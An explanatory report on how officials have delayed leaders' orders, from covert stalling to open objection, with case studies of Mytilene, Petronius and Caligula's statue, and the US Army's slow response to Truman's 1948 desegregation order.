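# Slow-walking orders: how officials' delay has checked leaders, and what changes when AI carries out the orders

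## What slow-walking is and how it differs from refusing

Slow-walking means deliberately delaying an order while appearing to carry it out, or at least without openly refusing it. Usually an official, officer or aide slow-walks an order from a president, minister or king. Some writers on government regard this as an informal check on impulsive leaders, while others see it as unelected staff overruling elected leaders. Software can now carry out some instructions with no official in between, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could remove the practical obstacles that have kept American presidents from controlling their own government.

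Harry Truman gave the best-known description of an order that is never carried out. Before the 1952 election, he tapped his desk and predicted that if General Dwight Eisenhower became president, he would sit there saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Truman felt sorry for Eisenhower, who he thought would find the presidency frustrating after the Army. The story comes from the political scientist Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960), and Peter Rodman retells it in *Bureaucracy, Democracy, and Legitimacy*, the opening chapter of his book *Presidential Command*. Rozenshtein's version places the remark after Eisenhower had won.

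We have the remark only on Neustadt's word, which is fairly good evidence of what Truman thought and weaker evidence of what happened to Eisenhower. As the political scientist Fred Greenstein noted, Neustadt knew Truman's White House from the inside but had to study Eisenhower's largely through the public record. One unnamed Eisenhower aide did tell him in 1958 that the president still reacted with "shocked surprise" when a decision had not been carried out or had been carried out wrongly. Neustadt added that the same was true of Truman, except that he reacted with resignation rather than surprise.

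Truman's "Nothing will happen" covers officials who are confused, overworked or short of money as well as those who are slow-walking an order. Neustadt attributed such inaction to the American constitution, which makes separate institutions share power, so that a president gets results mainly by persuading people. An agency that is slow to act on a president's order may be listening to Congress, which controls its budget.

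Some orders are carried out. Mayer (2001), in *With the Stroke of a Pen*, opens a chapter with Truman's remark and then argues against it. In January 1995, after Congress had balked at rescuing Mexico's economy, Bill Clinton used his own authority to provide $20 billion in loan guarantees from a fund that dated from 1934. In August 1998, three days after he had testified to a grand jury about Monica Lewinsky and with his presidency in doubt, the Navy fired dozens of cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan on his orders. Mayer also counts Truman's integration of the armed forces among the orders that mattered, though the Army resisted it for some time.

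Neustadt explained the difference by arguing that officials carry out a president's command without further pressure only under certain conditions, including that he has visibly committed himself to it, the wording is clear, the public knows of it, and the people receiving it accept his right to give it. An order for a missile strike meets most of these conditions. Most of the orders that aides later boasted of delaying met few of them, because they were angry instructions given privately to one aide late in the evening.

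### Why leaders depend on people they cannot watch

Political scientists and economists treat slow-walking as a principal-agent problem. The principal gives an instruction that the agent is supposed to carry out. The agent knows more about the job than the principal, may want something different, and does most of the work unobserved. The principal can watch more closely, but that takes time and staff, and the staff are agents too.

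Rozenshtein, a former junior lawyer in the Justice Department, puts the American executive branch at nearly 3 million employees and 400 agencies, and guesses that even a president who loves detail can keep track of only 20 or 30 major issues. Everything else goes to people he will never meet. They can slow-roll a directive, misread it, or quietly resist it, and some of them do not know what he wants.

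Appointing loyal people helps, up to a point. According to Rodman's chapter, an American president fills around three thousand political posts, several layers deep, compared with perhaps 100 to 120 for an incoming British government. But an assistant secretary who owes her job to the president still has to work through career staff who do not.

Leaders also tend to discover the gap late. Michael Herz made this point in discussing Jennifer Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019) on Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work. The people at the top never have perfect control over career employees, he argued, but this does little harm and may go unnoticed while everyone wants the same thing. Leaders notice it when they and their employees disagree, and by then they have been relying on a chain of command they have never really tested.

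### How officials do it

Legal History Blog's *A History of Bureaucratic Resistance* (2016) describes an earlier catalogue by Nou of the tactics civil servants have used to defy their superiors, some in good faith and some in bad. The law scholar Adam Shinar's list in *Dissenting from Within* (2013) runs from outright defiance to the ordinary work of setting priorities and interpreting rules. Five techniques of delay matter most for the cases in this report. The examples are invented unless they name someone.

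- **Sitting on a paper.** An aide leaves a dismissal letter in a drawer until the boss has calmed down, as H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, said he did with some of Nixon's orders.
- **Asking for more review.** An official sends the order to the legal department, knowing that the lawyers will take three weeks.
- **Asking for clarification.** A customs officer told to stop all shipments writes back to ask whether that includes the ones already at sea.
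- **Doing a reduced version.** An agency told to cancel every grant to a university cancels the two smallest and reports that the work is under way.
- **Losing the document.** Someone takes the paper off the desk before the leader can sign it, as Bob Woodward reported that Donald Trump's economic adviser Gary Cohn did with a letter ending a trade agreement.

All but the last are also things that a conscientious official does every week. Somebody really should ask about the ships at sea. This is what makes slow-walking hard to prove, and sometimes hard to notice. Shinar argues that official resistance can sit so deep in the routine of government that it goes undetected, and that the machinery meant to secure obedience also makes room for it. A legal review that exists to catch unlawful orders gives an unwilling official somewhere to park a lawful one. (He presents this as following from how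 institutions work, and says that it is not necessarily an empirical claim.)

In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, the political scientist Rachel Potter argues that American agencies time their regulations strategically. They can take years, even decades, to write a rule, which people usually blame on procedure or incompetence, but they also write some rules quickly, which few people notice. Here too, an outsider cannot tell just from how long a rule takes whether a slow agency is unable to go faster or is choosing not to.

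### Objecting, refusing, resigning, leaking, sabotaging

Officials who dislike an order have options besides slow-walking it, which differ mainly in who finds out about the disagreement. *Open objection* means telling the person who gave the order that one disagrees, before or instead of carrying it out. It can be less risky than people fear. One of the advisers quoted in NDTV's *2 Top Trump Advisers Were Asked Why They Don't Quit* recalled disagreeing with Trump on three things in the first 40 minutes of their first meeting, including NATO and torture, and getting the job anyway. This is his own account of a job interview, so it is weak evidence of what happens to an adviser who objects in his second year.

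Refusal goes further than slow-walking because the official says no and the order stops, at least until someone else takes it up. Under American law, according to a Civitas Institute commentary, nobody has to obey an unlawful order, a principle Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1804, but a superior may dismiss an official who disobeys a lawful one. *Civil Servant Suits*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, describes the right to resist unlawful orders as rarely used and little understood, and proposes that civil servants who rely on it could bring an executive order before a judge. If an official slow-walks the order instead, there is nothing for a court to rule on.

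Nou considers bureaucratic resistance historically ordinary. She was struck by how public it had become under the first Trump administration, with civil servants defying directives openly and in their official capacity. She doubts that such open disobedience is often justifiable in practice. It is not obvious that resistance hidden from superiors is any easier to justify.

An official who resigns leaves the chain of command, but the order remains in place for a successor. The usual terms for objecting and leaving are still *voice* and *exit*, from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Changing the administration from within*, a study of junior staff in Niger's refugee directorate, adds the "everyday resistance" that the political scientist James Scott described in 1985. According to the study, people who challenge the way an office works, especially those in its lower ranks, have to keep looking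 obedient to avoid sanctions. This explains a good deal of slow-walking.

A leaker tells outsiders, usually the press, about the order but may still carry it out on time. A saboteur carries it out in a way that makes it fail. Unlike an official who does a reduced version of an order to get less of the policy, a saboteur wants the public to see the policy go wrong. Chesa Boudin, a San Francisco district attorney whom voters recalled, complained that police officers had told crime victims there was nothing they could do and reminded them to vote in the recall. *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2025) presents a mathematical model of such conduct, in which officials who dislike a reform make public services worse so that voters will blame the politician behind it. In the model, officials do this most when voters are torn between the reform and the status quo,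 and it leaves voters less able to judge the reform by its results.

Bulman-Pozen and Pozen's *Uncivil Obedience* describes another related tactic, dissent through exaggerated or over-literal compliance with the rules. It can slow things down just as well, but people who use it generally want others to notice.

Slow-walking need not be secret. Truman, for example, plainly expected it. This report uses *covert stalling* to mean delay that the person who gave the order does not know about. Most of the arguments over whether slow-walking is defensible are about covert stalling.

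### Two things a delay can do

In an invented example, a health minister spends a Monday evening watching a television report about an ambulance that took fifty minutes to reach a dying man. She tells the head of her department to cancel the dispatch company's contract first thing in the morning. He thinks this is a mistake, because the department has no replacement ready and he suspects that a closed road caused the delay. He keeps that to himself and tells her office that the cancellation letter is with the lawyers. No letter goes out for a week.

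Suppose he spends the week checking the dispatch log, the cost of breaking the contract, and the earliest date another firm could take over. The next Monday he puts the letter back in front of her with his findings on top. Whether she signs it or tears it up, the decision is hers, and she makes it with a cooler head and better information than the week before.

Suppose instead he leaves the letter in the drawer and waits for the news coverage to fade. By the next Monday the minister is busy with a nurses' strike, nobody mentions the contract, and the company goes on dispatching ambulances. The official has now decided the matter, and the minister does not know that anyone overruled her. The public is probably better off if he was right about the road, but if the company had been losing calls for months, he has protected a bad contractor.

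For seven days nobody could tell these two versions apart. In both, the letter sits in the drawer, her office hears the same untruth, and the official may sincerely believe that he is giving her time to calm down. The versions differ only in whether the order then comes back to her. A *rash order* here means one that its giver would withdraw after a short time to reflect with the relevant facts. In the first version the official finds out whether her order was rash, while in the second he has to guess and will never be corrected if he is wrong.

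He could also have told her on Tuesday morning that he was holding the letter, why, and that he would send it if she confirmed. This is *pause-and-confirm*. Like the first version, it gives her a chance to think, but it does so without misleading her and lets her end the delay before the week is up. However, he has to face her while she is still angry.

### How a delayed order ends

A delayed order can end in four ways, and every case in the following sections falls under one, or occasionally two in turn.

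| Ending | What happens | The minister's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | The leader drops the order | She reads the dispatch log and tears the letter up |
| Lapsed | People forget the order, or the leader leaves office | The strike takes over her week, or she loses her post in a reshuffle |
| Overridden | The leader insists and gets it done | She asks on Friday where the letter is and waits until it goes |
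| Bypassed | The leader gives the order to someone else | She has her political adviser send it |

Only a withdrawal shows that the leader reconsidered. When an order lapses, the leader may have thought better of it, forgotten it, or assumed that somebody had already carried it out, and his silence doesn't show which. A leader who overrides or bypasses the officials delaying an order still wants it carried out. He may have weighed it again and reached the same answer, in which case the order was not rash and the delay only held it up, or he may only have lost patience. Accounts by the people he overrode seldom make clear which happened.

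Withdrawn orders also need careful interpretation. A leader may drop an order because an ally telephoned or the markets fell, when the official's delay did no more than keep the order from going out before then. That is a real contribution, since a letter can't be taken back once it is sent. But the account usually comes from the official who held the letter, who has good reason to remember that the leader was persuaded.

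## Two ancient delays: the ship to Mytilene and Caligula's statue

In 427 BC the Athenians withdrew an order after the ship carrying it had sailed. Mytilene, the leading city on the island of Lesbos and an ally of Athens, had revolted the year before, during Athens's long war with Sparta. The Athenian general Paches blockaded the city until it surrendered. Under the terms, the Mytilenians could send envoys to plead their case in Athens, and Paches promised not to kill, imprison or enslave any citizen until the envoys returned. Almost everything known about what followed comes from the *History of the Peloponnesian War* by Thucydides, an Athenian who lived through the war.

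### Athens votes twice

Paches sent the men he held most responsible for the revolt to Athens. The assembly, the mass meeting of citizens that decided Athenian policy, voted in anger to execute them and every other grown man in Mytilene, and to enslave the women and children. In the translation that Trumbull (2007) annotates in *The Revolt of Mytilene, 428-427 B.C*, the Athenians were angriest that an enemy fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to help the rebels, which they took as proof that the revolt had long been planned. They sent a galley with orders for Paches to act without delay.

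By the next day many Athenians thought it cruel to destroy a whole city for what some of its people had done. The Mytilenian envoys and their friends in Athens noticed the change of mood and asked the presiding officials to put the question again. The officials readily agreed because they saw that most citizens wanted a chance to reconsider. Cleon, who had carried the original motion, complained that a city is better off with bad laws it never changes than with good ones that have no authority. Diodotus answered that haste and passion were the two things most opposed to good counsel.

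Diodotus had also spoken against the killing the day before, and had lost. Thucydides does not suggest that the Athenians learned any new facts overnight. Apparently they were calmer when they heard much the same case from him again, and this time it won, although the show of hands was almost equal. Thucydides admits early in the work that he partly composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of what was at issue than of anyone's words. In another translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the winning motion was to judge the prisoners "at your leisure" and leave the rest of the city in peace.

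The assembly then sent a second galley to overtake the first, which had a lead of about a day and a night. The Mytilenian envoys stocked the second galley with wine and barley and promised its crew a large reward for arriving in time. The men ate at their oars and took turns to sleep. According to a note to the same translation, crews normally stopped for meals and anchored overnight, which explains how the second ship could gain so much. It also met no headwind. Thucydides writes that the first ship's crew was in no hurry on so horrible a business. The first ship still arrived slightly ahead. Paches had read the decree and was about to carry it out when the second ship came in.

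The evidence that the first rowers deliberately delayed the order is thin. Thucydides gives their motive without saying how he knew it. A crew that stopped for supper and slept at anchor would have made the same progress as one that rowed slowly out of disgust. Nor could the rowers have been stalling until the assembly changed its mind, because they had left before the second debate. If nobody had followed them, their slowness would have given the Mytilenians perhaps one more day. It still mattered a great deal, because if they had rowed as hard as the crew behind them, they would have reached Paches about a day before the reprieve, and he was under orders to act at once.

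Mytilene had already suffered badly from a slow voyage. Sparta had sent about forty ships to relieve the siege, but they wasted time rounding the Peloponnese and then crossed the Aegean without hurrying. They reached the coast opposite Mytilene about seven days after the city fell, and their admiral went home.

The reprieve did not cover the somewhat more than a thousand men whom Paches had sent to Athens. On Cleon's motion the Athenians executed them, and they also pulled down Mytilene's walls and took its ships. They divided the farmland of Lesbos into 3,000 plots, leaving out the land of one city that had stayed loyal. Of these plots, they set aside 300 for the gods and assigned the rest by lot to Athenians. The islanders kept farming the land and paid the new owners rent.

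### Petronius and the statue

In about AD 40 the Roman emperor Gaius, better known as Caligula, ordered Publius Petronius, the governor of Syria, to put up a statue of him in the Temple in Jerusalem. Jewish law forbade any such image. Two Jewish writers tell the story. Philo was in Italy on a delegation to the emperor when news of the order broke, and he wrote *Legatio ad Gaium* (the *Embassy to Gaius*) within a few years. The historian Josephus, who was a small child at the time, told the story briefly in the 70s in *The Wars of the Jews* and at more than twice the length in the 90s in *The Antiquities of the Jews*.

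Philo traces the order to Jamnia, where non-Jewish settlers had built a crude altar to the emperor and their Jewish neighbours had torn it down. A Roman tax official sent Caligula an exaggerated report, and Caligula responded by commissioning a colossal gilded statue for the Temple and ordering Petronius to escort it with half the army stationed on the Euphrates. Petronius expected the Jews to die rather than accept it, and he feared a war that might draw in Jewish communities far beyond Judaea. He was just as afraid of Caligula, who had a reputation for punishing officials for delay as well as disobedience.

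Philo says that Petronius's first excuse for delay was that the statue still had to be made. Nobody had sent one from Rome, so he hired the best craftsmen in Phoenicia to make it at Sidon. Meanwhile he summoned the Jewish priests and magistrates and urged them to submit, hoping that they would persuade the people. Instead, enormous crowds walked to Phoenicia to plead with him. They asked for a pause while they sent a delegation to Rome, arguing that a ruler's intentions often change and that those "adopted in anger are the quickest to change".

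Petronius then told the craftsmen to take plenty of time, because hurried work is often inferior. He refused to allow the delegation, which he thought too dangerous, and instead wrote to Caligula himself, without describing the protests accurately. He blamed the delay on the time that good sculpture takes and on the wheat harvest. Despairing farmers might burn their crops, he wrote, and the emperor was about to sail along the Syrian coast to Egypt with a huge retinue to feed.

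This was covert stalling, and it failed within one exchange of letters. Caligula was furious before he had finished reading, and he recognised the harvest as a pretext. But according to Philo, he was wary of governors who commanded large armies, so he hid his anger and sent a courteous reply. He praised Petronius's foresight, then told him to get on with the statue, since the harvest must be in by now.

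The appeal that moved Caligula came from Agrippa, a grandson of Herod the Great whom Caligula had made a king. Agrippa arrived in Rome knowing nothing of the plan, and when the emperor told him, he fainted and lay unconscious until the following evening. He then wrote a long letter begging Caligula to leave the Temple alone. Caligula partly relented. He wrote to Petronius telling him to leave the Temple alone, but to punish anyone outside Jerusalem who obstructed altars or images in the emperor's honour. Then he regretted even this. Philo reports that he had a second statue made in Rome, which he meant to bring over by ship and set up before anyone knew. Petronius, who had been told to stand down, would have had no chance to delay that one.

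### Where Josephus disagrees

In Josephus's *Antiquities*, Petronius hurries to obey, and there are no slow craftsmen. He gathers two legions, settles for the winter at Ptolemais on the coast, and plans to start the war in spring. Caligula commends his promptness. When the first crowds come to plead with him, Petronius is angry and tells them that disobedience would cost him his life. He changes his mind later, at Tiberias in Galilee, where for forty days people leave their fields unsown and lie down, offering their throats.

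Agrippa's brother Aristobulus and other notables asked Petronius to write to the emperor and warn him that unsown land would lead to banditry and unpaid tribute. Petronius agreed and told the crowd so. In the letter, Josephus says, he begged Caligula not to drive so many people to desperation and warned that if he killed them, he would lose their taxes and be cursed for all future ages. Privately, Petronius reasoned that the letter might persuade the emperor and that, if it didn't, he could begin the war then. His plan was close to pause-and-confirm, though he also told the crowd that he would rather suffer himself than see them die.

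Before Petronius's letter arrived, Agrippa had given Caligula a lavish dinner in Rome. The emperor, who had drunk a good deal, offered him anything he liked, and Agrippa asked him to give up the statue. Caligula agreed, partly because he did not want to break his word in front of so many witnesses. He wrote to Petronius that if the statue was already up it should stay, and if not, Petronius should send the army home. Then he read Petronius's letter. He took it as news of a revolt, accused Petronius of valuing Jewish gifts above his commands, and told him to be his own judge, which Josephus reads as an order to commit suicide. The ship carrying this message was slow, and news of Caligula's death reached Petronius first.

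The earlier and shorter version in the *Wars* leaves Agrippa out. Petronius takes his army back to Antioch before he writes to Caligula, who threatens him with death for being so slow. Storms hold up the messengers carrying the threat for three months, and news of Caligula's death reaches Petronius 27 days before they do.

| | Philo | Josephus, *Wars* | Josephus, *Antiquities* |
|---|---|---|---|
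| Petronius at the start | Reluctant; spins out the making of the statue | Marches in with three legions | Hurries in with two legions |
| What he tells Caligula | The sculptors need time and the harvest is due | The people's pleas, and the risk of losing both them and the country | The people's resolve, lost taxes and lasting infamy |
| Agrippa | Faints, then writes a letter | Does not appear | Asks for the favour at a dinner |
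| Caligula's reply to Petronius | Polite, but tells him to hurry | Threatens him with death | Orders him to punish himself |
| What becomes of the order | Caligula drops it, then secretly plans a new statue | Still in force when Caligula dies | Caligula drops it before condemning Petronius |

The Danish scholar Per Bilde compared these accounts in a 1978 study, reprinted as Bilde (2016) in *Collected Studies on Philo and Josephus*. He sorted historians into those who prefer Philo, those who prefer Josephus and the majority who combine the two. The accounts agree that Caligula gave the order, that Petronius came with an army, that mass protests and negotiations held up the project, and that it ended at about the time of the emperor's death in January 41. Two other sources offer a little support. The Roman historian Tacitus briefly reports that the Jews took up arms and that Caligula's death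 prevented a war. An ancient Jewish list of festival days includes one, in about late February, marking the day work stopped on something that "the enemy" had ordered for the Temple.

Whether Petronius stalled from the beginning is much less certain, and Bilde thinks he did not. He regards Philo's characters as stock heroes and villains. He finds the governor more believable in the opening of Josephus's accounts, where a dutiful official gets on with the job and slows down only after he has met the crowds. Philo's early date is in his favor, but he was in Italy and could hardly have known what Petronius said to his sculptors, let alone what he was thinking. Josephus's later account has weaknesses too. In it, Petronius sees rain fall from a clear sky as a sign of God's approval, and the historian E. Mary Smallwood found a "fairytale ring" in the banquet. She preferred Philo's version, in which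 Agrippa writes a letter, though its wording is probably Philo's own, according to a commentary on *On the Embassy to Gaius*.

Even the length of the delay is uncertain, because Philo and Josephus place the crisis in different seasons. The letter in Philo's account cites the harvest, while the protesters in Josephus are neglecting to sow.

It is also unclear whether the order was rash. Bilde argues that the destruction of an imperial altar at Jamnia looked close to rebellion from Rome, and that Caligula meant the statue as a punishment. He rejects the popular explanation that Caligula was mad. He suggests that Caligula became willing to drop the plan once he learned that the events at Jamnia had not been a revolt and that the punishment would be expensive. If so, better information changed his mind, though in Philo's account he changed it back when left to himself.

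### Two principals with second thoughts

The Athenians publicly reconsidered within a day, and the first ship's slow voyage to Mytilene gave their new decision time to take effect. In Judaea, Petronius's delay lasted until Caligula lost patience and then died. Agrippa is the only person reported to have changed Caligula's mind, and Petronius's own letter made the emperor angrier in all three accounts. But Petronius's delay also left time for a change of mind to matter. According to the *Antiquities*, Caligula's concession applied only if the statue was not yet standing, so Agrippa could not have stopped it if Petronius had finished the job on time.

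The two delays also protected different people. Thucydides gives the rowers no personal motive beyond distaste for the errand. Petronius wanted to avoid a war and protect his own life, and Agrippa's family wanted the fields sown partly because the protest was in territory that Caligula had recently given to Agrippa. Those motives don't make the delay wrong, but they show how easily prudence and mercy can lead an official to the same decision.

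Diodotus could oppose the killing one day, lose, and oppose it again the next, risking nothing worse than Cleon's insults. Petronius had no second meeting to wait for, and no legal grace period like the thirty days that the emperor Theodosius later required before harsh sentences took effect. In Philo's account, Petronius hid his reasons for delaying, but Caligula guessed them. In Josephus's account, he stated them openly and Caligula sentenced him to death.

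## The US Army's delay of Truman's 1948 desegregation order

In 1948 Truman gave the armed forces an order that the Army took six years to carry out. This was four years before he predicted that nothing would happen when Eisenhower gave orders. At the time, the Army kept most Black soldiers in separate units, limited them to about 10 percent of its strength and closed many jobs to them. Truman signed *Executive Order 9981* (1948) on 26 July, declaring that there should be "equality of treatment and opportunity" in the services regardless of race, colour, religion or national origin.

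Truman's order was a considered response to months of pressure, and he never withdrew it. In October 1947 a committee he had appointed recommended ending segregation in the forces. A. Philip Randolph, who led the sleeping-car porters' union, then threatened to urge young men of both races to refuse the draft while the Army remained segregated. In a poll of young, educated Black Americans, 71 percent of those of draft age said they would support such a campaign. Truman also needed Black votes in the November 1948 election. Morris MacGregor describes these pressures in "The President Intervenes", a chapter of the Army's official history, *Integration of the Armed Forces*.

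### What the order left open

Truman's order does not contain the word "segregation", though the National Archives now describes it as abolishing segregation. The *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper, noticed the omission at the time and questioned his sincerity. Truman told the services to act "as rapidly as possible", but with due regard for the time they needed to make changes "without impairing efficiency or morale". He set no date and did not say who would judge efficiency. He also created a committee of seven to examine the services' practices and recommend changes, but it could not give orders.

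At about the time Truman signed the order, General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, who had not heard about it, told instructors at Fort Knox that the Army would have to keep segregation as long as the country did. When reporters asked Truman about the remark, he said the order meant integration, according to *Service Interests Versus Presidential Intent*, another of MacGregor's chapters. Bradley apologised for the confusion. After that, Army leaders who read the order more narrowly knew that Truman disagreed with them.

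Kenneth Royall, the civilian Secretary of the Army, led the resistance to the order. He argued that segregation was not in itself discrimination, and that the Army was therefore already complying. The Army's policy came from the Gillem Board, a panel of generals that in 1946 recommended a wider range of jobs for Black soldiers while keeping the separate units and the quota. The White House Historical Association quotes Royall's description of the policy as "equality of opportunity on the basis of segregation". He also argued that the Army should follow rather than lead the nation in social matters.

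Royall objected openly, but he was also stalling. In September 1948 he told his staff to plan a trial of a large integrated unit, and they drew up a year-long experiment in Kentucky. In December he told James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, that he would go ahead only if the other services did the same. They refused, as Royall had probably expected, and the trial never took place. MacGregor is sure that Royall meant the plan to gain time, but less sure of his other motives.

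The American commander in Europe, Lieutenant General Clarence Huebner, asked to place Black infantry platoons inside his white cavalry regiments. The Army staff turned him down, partly because the change would embarrass them at home. In March 1949 the Adjutant General, who sent out the Army's instructions, told commanders that it would be "strategically unwise" to republish the segregation policy while the president's committee was meeting, but that the policy would stay in force. The evidence is better here than in most cases in this history of delay because the Army put its intention in writing.

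### The Air Force and the Navy

The Air Force had been part of the Army until 1947 and had followed the same racial policy. Its leaders had a plan for integration by November 1948 but held it back for some months, partly to see whether they could agree on a joint plan with Royall. When integration began in June 1949, the Air Force had 106 Black units and 167 mixed ones. Eight months later it had 59 Black units and about 1,300 mixed ones, according to *Freedom to Serve* (1950), the final report of Truman's President's Committee on Equality of Treatment and Opportunity in the Armed Services. By then about 74 percent of the Air Force's roughly 25,000 Black members were serving in integrated units. Most commanders had expected trouble but told the committee's staff that there had been none.

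The Navy had opened all its general jobs to Black sailors in February 1946, but in December 1948 about 62 percent of them still worked as servants in the Steward's Branch, and the Navy had four Black officers. In June 1949 it agreed to give chief stewards the rank of chief petty officer and to recruit Black sailors more actively. Thomas Reid, who chaired the Defense Department's personnel board, said the Navy administered an acceptable policy poorly, while the Army administered a poor policy satisfactorily.

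The Army did have a harder job. Black men made up 9 to 10 percent of its enlisted force, compared with 7.2 percent in the Air Force and under 5 percent in the Navy. It also had to accept draftees whom the other services would have rejected for their test scores. The committee took this seriously and never asked the Army to integrate all at once.

### How the committee used the Army's own records

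Charles Fahy, who chaired the committee, thought Americans would side with the generals in any public quarrel because the generals had just won a war. He therefore set out to persuade the services. Army witnesses readily accepted the moral case against segregation but treated it as irrelevant to winning battles. Bradley testified that integration might simplify administration and spread battle losses more evenly between the races, but that forcing it on the Army too early would damage morale.

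Edwin Kenworthy, the committee's executive secretary, suggested challenging the Army on its own terms by asking whether segregation was efficient. Truman's order required the services to supply whatever information the committee needed, and Kenworthy found Roy Davenport, a Black civilian in the Army's manpower office, who could interpret it. At Kenworthy's home one evening in April 1949, Fahy handed round the Army's latest policy statement, which he was inclined to approve. Davenport said it was worthless because its language was so vague that training centres could go on excluding qualified Black soldiers without breaking it. Fahy reread the document in a corner of the room, and people who were there remembered his face flushing with anger.

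MacGregor tells this story in *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense*, based on what those present recalled later. Davenport and Major James Fowler, a Black personnel officer, then explained figures from the Army's own records to the committee. Of the Army's 490 job specialties, 198 had no places for Black soldiers. Men leaving basic training could attend 106 school courses, but only 21 had places for Black recruits. The Army could not fill many of the closed jobs. For example, it was short 143 attendants for its fixed radio transmitters but had not authorised any Black soldiers to do that work.

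Army officials replied that training men for jobs that did not exist in Black units would be wasteful. But those jobs were missing only because the Army kept the units separate. A Black division could not use as many kinds of specialist as the rest of the Army, however able its men were.

The quota had a similar effect. From April to November 1949 the Army accepted no new Black recruits, whatever their school marks, because it had reached its 10 percent limit. Yet it kept re-enlisting men of both races who scored far below the standard for newcomers. Army leaders said the quota protected the Army from an influx of poorly qualified men, but the committee concluded that it was keeping better ones out.

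In May 1949 the committee recommended that the Army open every job and every school to qualified soldiers of any race, assign them to any unit, and abolish the quota.

### Seven versions of a plan

Louis Johnson, who succeeded Forrestal, asked each service in April 1949 how it would carry out Truman's policy. Gordon Gray replaced Royall that spring, and the Army changed its answers slowly.

| Date | What the Army offered | What became of it |
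|---|---|---|
| Spring 1949 | A description of its existing policy | Johnson rejected it |
| 26 May 1949 | A defence of the same policy, with Black companies in white battalions as a later step | Johnson rejected it on the advice of Reid and the committee |
| 5 July 1949 | A new outline that kept separate units and the quota | Fahy and the Army reached a stalemate |
| 30 September 1949 | All jobs and schools open, but the quota and most limits on assignment kept | Johnson approved it without consulting the committee; Truman called it a progress report |
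| 25 November 1949 | A draft regulation with much the same limits | Fahy rejected it |
| 16 January 1950 | Qualified Black soldiers could go to any unit | The committee accepted it |
| 27 March 1950 | Enlistment open to all races from April | It took effect, with a private proviso |

In October some commanders followed the September plan as written and began placing Black specialists in white units. On 27 October officials on the Army staff sent a second message forbidding them to do this without orders from Washington. Kenworthy routinely left his Pentagon office and desk unlocked, hoping that Black employees in the message centres would bring him anything suspicious. A few days later he found the message in his drawer and took it to an editor at the *Washington Post*. Gray learned from the newspapers what his own staff had done and had the message rescinded. This was covert stalling, which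 the staff had hidden from their secretary as well as from the president.

Davenport later told Gray in person that the staff had deceived him about papers he was signing. Kenworthy thought that conversation was decisive in changing Gray's mind about assignments. MacGregor gives more weight to the White House, which wanted to avoid a public row that the committee was willing to have. He also credits a meeting on 27 December, at which Fahy asked Gray and the new chief of staff, J. Lawton Collins, to try mixed assignments. Gray objected that this would end segregation completely, but agreed.

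The quota was the last thing the Army gave up. On 1 March 1950 Gray wrote to Truman that the Army would drop the quota on the understanding that it could bring back racial limits if the share of Black soldiers became "disproportionate", and Truman agreed.

Kenworthy had heard from inside the Army's personnel staff that obstructionists there hoped the committee would hand in its report and disband. The committee reported on 22 May 1950, and Truman relieved it of its duties on 6 July. By then the Army had added seven specialties to the forty it had opened to mixed assignment in January, and had disbanded the small staff agency that was supposed to monitor the policy. Kenworthy concluded that the Army meant to do as little as possible. Davenport later thought this too gloomy because the Army had started to change for other reasons.

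### Korea

The Korean War began in June 1950, and the Army doubled in size within five months. The Black share of first-time recruits rose from 8.2 percent in March to 25.2 percent in August. Some Black units grew to 60 percent over their authorised strength while white units in Korea were short of men. In August the 9th Infantry Regiment put two Black officers and 89 Black enlisted men into its depleted white battalions. By May 1951 about 61 percent of the infantry companies in the Eighth Army, the American force in Korea, were at least partly integrated. At home, training commanders could not predict how many men of each race would arrive, so they stopped separating them by race. All nine training divisions were integrated by March 1951, and nobody reported a racial incident.

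According to MacGregor in *The Army Integrates*, local commanders integrated their units because they needed to, not because the Army staff told them to. General Mark Clark, who headed the Army Field Forces, was still asking for the quota to be restored. In April 1951, almost three years after Truman's order, 98 percent of the Army's Black soldiers were still in segregated units. EBSCO, a reference publisher, dates the end of the last such units to September 1954, more than a year and a half after Truman left office.

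Truman overrode the Army's delay, but only after years. He backed the committee whenever the dispute reached him, and by 1950 he had the rules he wanted. MacGregor does not think Truman's command was enough. He argues that integration came mainly because Army leaders finally accepted the committee's argument about efficiency after seeing mixed units fight.

### What the delay cost, and what anyone could have known

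The delay harmed Black soldiers most. They missed training, skilled work and the promotions that went with it, and from April to November 1949 new Black recruits could not join. Many then went to war in units the Army had been told were badly designed. In the Second World War it had sent Black units into battle with 49 percent of their men in the lowest test grade, compared with about 5 percent in white combat units. In September 1950 a division commander in Korea asked to withdraw the Black 24th Infantry Regiment from combat, calling it untrustworthy, and to spread its men through other units. The delay also harmed white soldiers, who fought beside overstretched units or in battalions that were short of men.

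Obstruction accounted for only part of the six years. Truman had told the committee to take all the time it needed, and said publicly, "You can't do it all at once." Soldiers who had been shut out of technical schools also needed time to complete the training. But the delay did not lead Truman to reconsider, and the Air Force had shown how much a service could do in eight months.

Evidence available at the time could help distinguish the officers' concern for military effectiveness from prejudice. Some of it supported the officers. In wartime tests 51.6 percent of Black enlisted men had scored below 70, compared with 14.4 percent of white ones, and Bradley cited the poor record of a Black division. But both facts counted at least as strongly against separate units, which concentrated low scorers and wasted high scorers. The officers also claimed that white soldiers would not serve beside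 Black ones, which the Army had already tested. In 1945 about 2,500 Black volunteers had fought in Europe in platoons attached to white companies. Three out of four white soldiers surveyed afterwards said that serving beside these volunteers had changed their attitude towards Black people. The Army did not publish the survey during the war, on the grounds that the experiment was unrepresentative and publication might cause trouble. Collins had seen those platoons himself, and later cited them to explain why he had favoured integration earlier than many of his colleagues.

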